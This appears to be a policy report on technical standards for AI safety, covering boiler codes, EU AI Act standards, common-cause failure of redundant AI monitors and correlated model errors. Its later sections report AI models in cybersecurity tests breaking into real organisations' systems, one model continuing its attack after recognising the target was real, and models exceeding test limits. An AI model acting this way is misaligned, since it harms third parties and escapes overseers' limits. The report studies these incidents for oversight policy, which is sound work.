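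In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts issued boiler rules two years later and Ohio followed in 1911. A boiler legal in one state could be illegal in the next, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to want a single code. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 and published its first code, the 1914 edition, in 1915. States then made it law one by one. In later decades boiler explosions became rare, even though engineers raised working pressures many times over.

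The code was not the only reason boiler deaths fell. Between 1880 and 1910, before the code existed, the steam power used in American factories grew roughly sixfold while the number of deaths hardly changed, so deaths per unit of power fell by about 80 per cent. Steel had replaced iron, designs had improved, and insurers' inspectors had been visiting factories for decades. After 1915, many factories also scrapped their boilers and bought electricity from power stations.

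The effect of law is easier to isolate with railway locomotives. In 1911, Congress required railways to have their locomotive boilers inspected and gave federal inspectors the power to take unsafe ones out of service. According to the chief inspector's reports, failures of these boilers and their fittings killed 91 people in the year to June 1912 and 13 in the year to June 1915. The railways could not have replaced most of their locomotives in three years, so new technology is unlikely to explain much of the fall. The ASME code can't explain it either, because it had only just appeared. Legal duties and the inspectors' authority probably caused most of the fall.

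Insurers stayed involved after the states took over, and their inspectors often did the official checks. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion has a reason to employ good inspectors.

Boiler inspectors had two advantages that AI inspectors lack. They could test a boiler's strength without risking a steam explosion by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working limit. No such overload test exists for a frontier model. Boilers also exploded often enough for engineers to learn what to forbid, though a national code came only after half a century of explosions.

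### What inspection adds to a rule

The economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson measured the effect of enforcement in a 2012 study in *Science*. California's workplace safety agency had chosen some of its inspections at random from lists of workplaces in dangerous industries. The economists compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have inspected but didn't. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. They found no sign that inspection reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

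Both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the difference between them shows what an inspector's visit adds to a rule that is already law. It probably understates the value of having inspectors at all, since some uninspected firms may have taken care in case one came. Random selection also makes this better evidence than the studies of certificates, whose holders had chosen to apply. But the injuries were mostly everyday ones with visible causes, such as an unguarded saw. An inspector of AI systems would need the skill and access to find hazards that the developer may not have noticed.

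### The EU's wait for its AI standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The two bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The delay in writing the standards then led the EU to postpone part of the law. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts a year later. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) explains that without a postponement, companies would have faced obligations before the technical specifications were finished, and that several countries had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce them. An amending law known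 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on 24 July, nine days before the first deadline. It postponed the first set of rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by a year, to August 2028.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out the same month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it sets requirements for the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal listed it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The presumption does not cover accuracy or human oversight, which fall under other articles. The EU has therefore begun with a management-system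 standard, the kind that constrains the product least directly. In *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), WITNESS, a human rights group that sits on the committee, expects the remaining standards by early 2027.

None of these standards was written for the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote between September 2024 and July 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code promise to assess four dangers in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety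 and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Act still binds companies that refuse the code, but it states their duties in general terms. Following the code is a practical way to show compliance, but only a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity. A maker of recruitment software will therefore have more precise legal instructions than the developer of the model inside it.

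### American state laws and Australia's plan

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and explain how they take account of national and international standards, but the law doesn't specify which standards they must meet. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York is assigning oversight to a new office within its financial regulator.

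The US federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, that officials were negotiating benchmarks and timelines for releasing advanced models.

Australia announced a stricter plan on 10 November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier companies. The companies would have to secure their systems, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. A new regulator, with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute, could impose "significant penalties". The government calls the scheme the Australian AI Standards, but these would be legal duties rather than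 technical standards in the usual sense.

The independent evaluation and the dedicated regulator would fill two gaps in California's law. But there is no draft bill yet, and the government has not decided who counts as a frontier company, what evaluators may see or how large the penalties will be.

### Nine doublings

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can do, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them, doubles about every four months. A standard that takes three years to write would therefore arrive nine doublings after the committee's first meeting:

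36 ÷ 4 = 9, and 2^9 = 512.

If AI agents could do one-hour tasks when the committee first met, they would be able to do tasks of 512 hours, about three months of full-time work, when it published. The same arithmetic applies to documents that people have actually written:

| Document | Time taken | Growth in task length at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| US incident practices, from the Hugging Face break-in to publication | 3 months | 1.7 times |
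| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 9 months | 5 times |
| EN 18286, from the Commission's request to publication | 38 months | 700 times |
| An average European standard, if a proposed reform works | 4 years | 4,000 times |
| An average European standard today | 6 years | 260,000 times |

The last two rows show how badly the schedules match. They are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. O'Keefe and colleagues expected standards bodies to update their work faster than regulators because standards bodies have less bureaucracy. That may be true of revisions, but the EU took a little over three years to turn its proposal for the AI Act into law, and CEN-CENELEC took about as long to produce one standard.

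The voluntary documents in the table were the quickest to write, because their writers did not need dozens of national delegations to agree. Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* reports that in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC announced measures to bring the AI standards out sooner. It let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if it had passed the previous one. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, leaders of several of the standards projects asked for the normal procedure back. Their request was reasonable, because broad agreement is a large part of what entitles a private text to legal force.

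The Commission proposed a wider reform on 6 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would let companies use interim results to help show conformity, let other organisations contribute when the need is urgent, and clarify when the EU may use "common specifications" in place of a standard that isn't ready. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that deadlines would become binding. The European Parliament and member states still have to approve the proposal.

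The objection that standards take too long to write applies more to some parts of a standard than to others, because the parts become outdated at different rates. A set of test questions can become useless within months, once models have learned the answers. A limit based on the computing power used in training lasts longer, but it too becomes outdated as developers get more ability from the same computing power. A rule that nobody may alter an agent's logs, or that someone outside the training team must approve a release, makes as much sense for an agent that performs three-month tasks as for one that performs one-hour tasks.

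Process rules can still become outdated. A requirement that a person read every agent's transcript might have been practical in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 the Hugging Face investigators had to use a model for most of that reading. The rules that last longest also tend to limit the danger least directly, and evidence from chemical plants shows that some process rules achieve little.

Legislators could combine the two kinds with a law that rarely changes but requires developers to pass whatever tests a public institute currently lists. The institute could replace a test within weeks. Australia's proposed duty to respond to updated standards might work this way. The institute would hold considerable power over companies, so the law would need to limit what the institute may demand and let developers appeal.

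Standards are slow to write, and they also have trouble influencing the leading companies. Cihon made this second point in 2022 but thought the difficulty could be overcome, perhaps by a separate standards body for AI safety. Even a late standard has some value if several companies will eventually build a dangerous capability. Suppose the leader builds it now, ten others build it over the next three years, and the standard takes two years. The standard would be in force for the companies that arrive in the third year, but it would come too late to prevent a catastrophe caused by the leader's first model.

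### Who writes the rules

In a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) conceded that industry supplies most of the participants in its AI standards work, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. WITNESS, which joined the work through the British standards body in March 2026, reports similar attendance. Few public-interest groups can spare experts for years of meetings, although anyone can take part in principle.

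Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that large technology companies use this position to keep the standards permissive. Its evidence includes interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying. Also, a majority on a committee doesn't prove that the committee wrote a weak standard, but outsiders have little chance to check whether it did. The European Ombudsman noted concerns that the public cannot see the AI committee's agendas, minutes or composition. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

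The EU has moved some way towards openness. In March 2024, its highest court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, which had been sold under copyright (Euronews, 2024). The October 2026 proposal would make standards written under EU law free to read. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). People can criticise a finished standard once it is free to read, but they also need the minutes to find out who weakened a draft.

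The law professor Cofone (2026) complains more broadly, in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, that AI providers increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. Frontier safety policies fit this description, since each company chooses its own thresholds, and SB 53 requires a company to publish its framework but does not set the thresholds. The description fits the EU's committees less well, because companies there have to reach agreement with competitors, customers and national delegations.

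The usual defence of giving developers most of the votes is that only they know enough, but their expertise is a reason to question them closely and make them share their data instead. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and SB 53 relies on them for that reason. An outsider who has never trained a frontier model could easily require a test that doesn't work. But knowing best how a model behaves gives developers no special authority on how much risk the public should bear. The ASME's original seven-member boiler committee included two professors and an engineer from an insurance company as well as boiler and steel makers.

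In the EU, the Commission is supposed to check standards on the public's behalf by refusing to list inadequate ones. It may not rewrite their technical content, and its officials attend the committee as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards, while the committee had more than 200 registered experts.

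## How a shared standard can raise the risk

When a law adopts a standard, a mistake in the standard reaches every company that complies. Without a shared standard, companies would make different mistakes at different times. A standard can therefore make each system safer and still make it more likely that many fail at once.

### The beta-factor model

A hospital buys two generators so that one can run if the other breaks down. But if both draw fuel from the same contaminated tank, they stop together. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to estimate the risk of such common-cause failures. If each system fails with probability p, the model assigns a share β of those failures to causes that strike every copy at once, and the rest to causes that strike one copy alone. The basic version, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, neglects the chance that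 separate failures coincide. With that chance included, two systems fail together with a probability of very nearly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

In an invented example, two monitors watch an AI agent, and each misses a dangerous action 1 per cent of the time. If they are fully independent, β is zero and both miss it once in 10,000 times. A standard then prescribes one detection method for both. Each monitor's miss rate halves to 0.5 per cent, but 10 per cent of the remaining misses now have a shared cause:

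0.1 × 0.005 + (0.9 × 0.005)² ≈ 0.00052.

Each monitor is twice as good as before, yet a dangerous action is about five times as likely to get past both. The standard would have to keep β below about 1.5 per cent for the pair to be at least as reliable as before. Adding a third monitor of the same design would hardly help, because the shared cause would make all three fail.

The result depends on how independent the systems were to begin with, and on whether a disaster requires both to fail:

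| | Each fails | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard, fully independent | 1 per cent | 1 in 10,000 | 199 in 10,000 |
| Before the standard, if β was already 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 11 in 10,000 | 189 in 10,000 |
| After the standard, with β at 10 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 5 in 10,000 | 95 in 10,000 |

If β was already 10 per cent, the standard halves the joint risk too, and would raise it only by more than doubling β. If a single failure is enough for a disaster, as when either of two developers could lose control of a dangerous model, the standard helps in both cases. The danger arises when systems back each other up, or when society can cope with one failure but not with many at once.

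### Banks that measure risk in the same way

The best-studied case is Basel II, a set of bank capital rules. In 2001, an international committee of bank supervisors proposed letting banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. The usual measure was value-at-risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in 100. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) objected that such models treat risk as something the banks' own trades do not affect, like the weather.

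Suppose a bank holds $500 million of shares and its model estimates the value-at-risk at 2 per cent, or $10 million, which is the most its capital allows. When markets become turbulent, the estimate doubles to 4 per cent, so the bank has to sell half its shares. One bank can do that without much effect on prices. But if 20 such banks do it together, their $5 billion of sales pushes prices down, which raises measured risk again and forces further sales. In the flash crash, sales by some programs similarly triggered sales by others.

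Daníelsson and colleagues write that the trades of different firms more or less cancel out in calm markets, but that in a crisis similar models can lead firms to make the same trade. They describe how the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days in October 1998, after many banks and funds had made the same bet and then rushed to close it. No rule required that bet, so the episode shows what uniform behaviour can do, but not that regulation causes it. Their evidence about regulation comes from simulations, in which value-at-risk limits stopped bolder firms from buying when cautious ones had to sell. They say they oppose this way of measuring risk, not regulation itself.

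Research after the 2008 financial crisis supported much of the mechanism. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad reported in 2011 that American insurers under more pressure from capital rules were more likely to sell corporate bonds after a downgrade. Prices of the bonds most exposed to forced selling fell and later recovered, which suggests that the rule, rather than bad news, caused part of the fall. In 2014, Adrian and Shin found that the large American investment banks had kept their value-at-risk in line with their capital, so they cut their borrowing and holdings sharply as measured risk rose. The survey chapter *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* concludes that prudent behaviour by each institution can amplify a crisis for all of them.

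None of this proves that Basel II caused the 2008 crisis. American banks had not yet put it into effect, though earlier rules already let banks use value-at-risk for their trading. The evidence is stronger for the claim that shared rules made the selling worse.

### A standard with a suspected backdoor

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods of generating them. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve, and the standard did not explain where the points came from.

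At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s to make its output, and multiplies P by s to make its next secret. In 2007, the Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that whoever had chosen the points might know a number d for which P = dQ. That person could recover sQ from the output and calculate

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which gives the next secret and therefore all later output. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but this only means that the eavesdropper has about 65,000 possibilities to try.

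Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against using the method and withdrew it in 2014, seven years after the public warning. Nobody has published the number d, so the backdoor remains unproven, but the design was still dangerous in practice. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers showed that someone had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of the generator with another point. Anyone who knew the matching d could read traffic that customers believed was private.

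The harm could have been far wider, but most products did not use Dual_EC_DRBG because the standard also offered three other methods that were much faster.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand.

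The CrowdStrike outage was a case of market concentration. No standard required the affected airlines and hospitals to buy from CrowdStrike, and its competitors' customers were unaffected. Less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers failed. But a standard that led every operator to install the same component could produce the same concentration.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

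AI models from different developers often make the same errors, so a company that uses one model to check another may miss some of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

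These percentages are not values of β, because β measures how often a failure strikes both systems, whereas Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. But identical wrong answers are a particular danger for oversight, because agreement looks like confirmation. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself. The advice to have investigators cross-check with a model from a different family is sensible, but the check probably offers less protection than it seems to.

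The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each invited the top quarter of applicants to interview. If the firms chose independently, 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, about 20 per cent got none.

Other studies have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of some 12,000 questions, often with the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In the Colombian test, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time,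 less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting did not reliably pick out the correct answer.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. The 71-model test used a popular question set called MMLU, and Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6 per cent of its questions contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing a mistake. Faulty questions could account for up to about two fifths of the apparent errors of a model that scores 85 per cent. This would also help explain why the best models agree most.

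No standard caused these correlations, which probably come from similar training data and methods. A standard has less diversity to destroy among AI models than it had among bank traders, so the case with β already at 10 per cent may be more realistic than the fully independent case. But people who rely on a second model as a safeguard also start with less protection, so losing any more of it matters more.

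### One tester and four developers

In 2026, a single mistake at one supplier led to break-ins by models from four developers. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests how well models can hack before their release. It has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, and the models were told they had none, but the test machines were online. In one scenario, Irregular had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real website, and some models attacked the real one.

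Anthropic published the first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models entered the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI (2026) confirmed a similar case on 4 August. The same week, Meta confirmed that Irregular was involved in Meta's case, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Google disclosed its case on 18 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) gives the sequence.

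Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the firm had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). But the earliest break-ins Anthropic found date from April, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about three months. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three scenarios that shared the open connection.

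The shared error exposed all four developers, but the models reacted differently, which affected how much damage followed. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer internal model stopped. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped itself in each of its three cases.

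This case also involved a shared supplier rather than a shared standard, but a standard that required outside testing could send many more developers to the few firms able to provide it. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI accredits only a handful of testers, a weakness at one of them, or a faulty test that they all use, could affect most of the industry.

### False assurance

A certificate can also raise the risk by changing how people use an agent. If certification halves an agent's failures per task, but its owner then gives it three times as many tasks, total failures rise by half. The owner might also check the agent's work less often.

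The ratings of American mortgage securities before 2008 are an extreme example of such reliance. Capital rules let banks hold less capital against securities with the top rating, so a rating affected which securities banks bought as well as how safe they thought those securities were. Daníelsson and colleagues had warned in 2001 that outsiders could hardly observe how good the rating agencies' estimates were. In 2011, the official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

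Certifying an organisation's procedures can mislead people about its product. For years, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, which allowed the company to sell its implants throughout the EU. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. By then, several hundred thousand women had received the company's implants. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI companies likewise cover a company's management system, not its model.

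Careless firms may also gain the most from a certificate. Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

It is harder to establish whether people take more risks because something is certified. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. But Cohen and Einav, studying American seat-belt laws in 2003, found no sign that belted drivers became more reckless. Direct evidence for AI is very limited, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether people supervise an AI agent less once it has a certificate. Researchers could easily run one by giving two groups the same agent, telling only one group that it has a certificate, and counting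 the planted errors each group misses.

### When a standard can avoid these dangers

Defenders of standards can reply that a standard need not make systems alike, because it can require diversity or specify a result and leave the method open. A standard can also spread a repair as quickly as a fault.

Requiring diversity is reasonable for backups, and aircraft makers already use it. Airbus airliners, for example, have flight-control computers of different designs, with software from separate teams. But separate teams can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million test cases, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent, because some cases were hard for everyone. A standard for AI monitors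 should therefore require developers to measure how often the monitors fail together, instead of accepting different brands as proof of diversity.

Different choices about the test environment can still lead to a similar failure. In a separate set of tests in July 2026, the UK's AISI deliberately gave models internet access but, as OpenAI explains, did not tell them clearly how they could use it. AISI found 19 events in which models from two developers went beyond the tests' limits.

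Leaving the method open works if companies can meet the target in different ways without all having to act at once. Basel II did not meet this condition because, although it let banks build their own models, a common type of limit could still force them to sell at the same time.

A shared fix is valuable when someone finds the fault before it has caused damage everywhere, and when the damaged systems can still receive the fix. Irregular's case largely met both conditions. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a related break-in on 29 July, and one supplier could close the gap for all its customers. CrowdStrike issued its fix quickly, but many of the machines that needed it could not receive it. The firm has since released such updates in stages, so that a faulty one should disable a few computers before it reaches the rest. NIST's seven-year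 delay shows that a standards body may also need an outside deadline for responding to a credible warning.

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors added a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure to the Basel rules. This ratio is largely independent of banks' risk models. It is crude, and banks complain that it treats safe and risky assets alike, but an error in a risk model can't easily make it fail. A standard for AI agents could similarly back up a learned monitor with a fixed cap on payments, so that a dangerous action would have to get past two safeguards that work in different ways.
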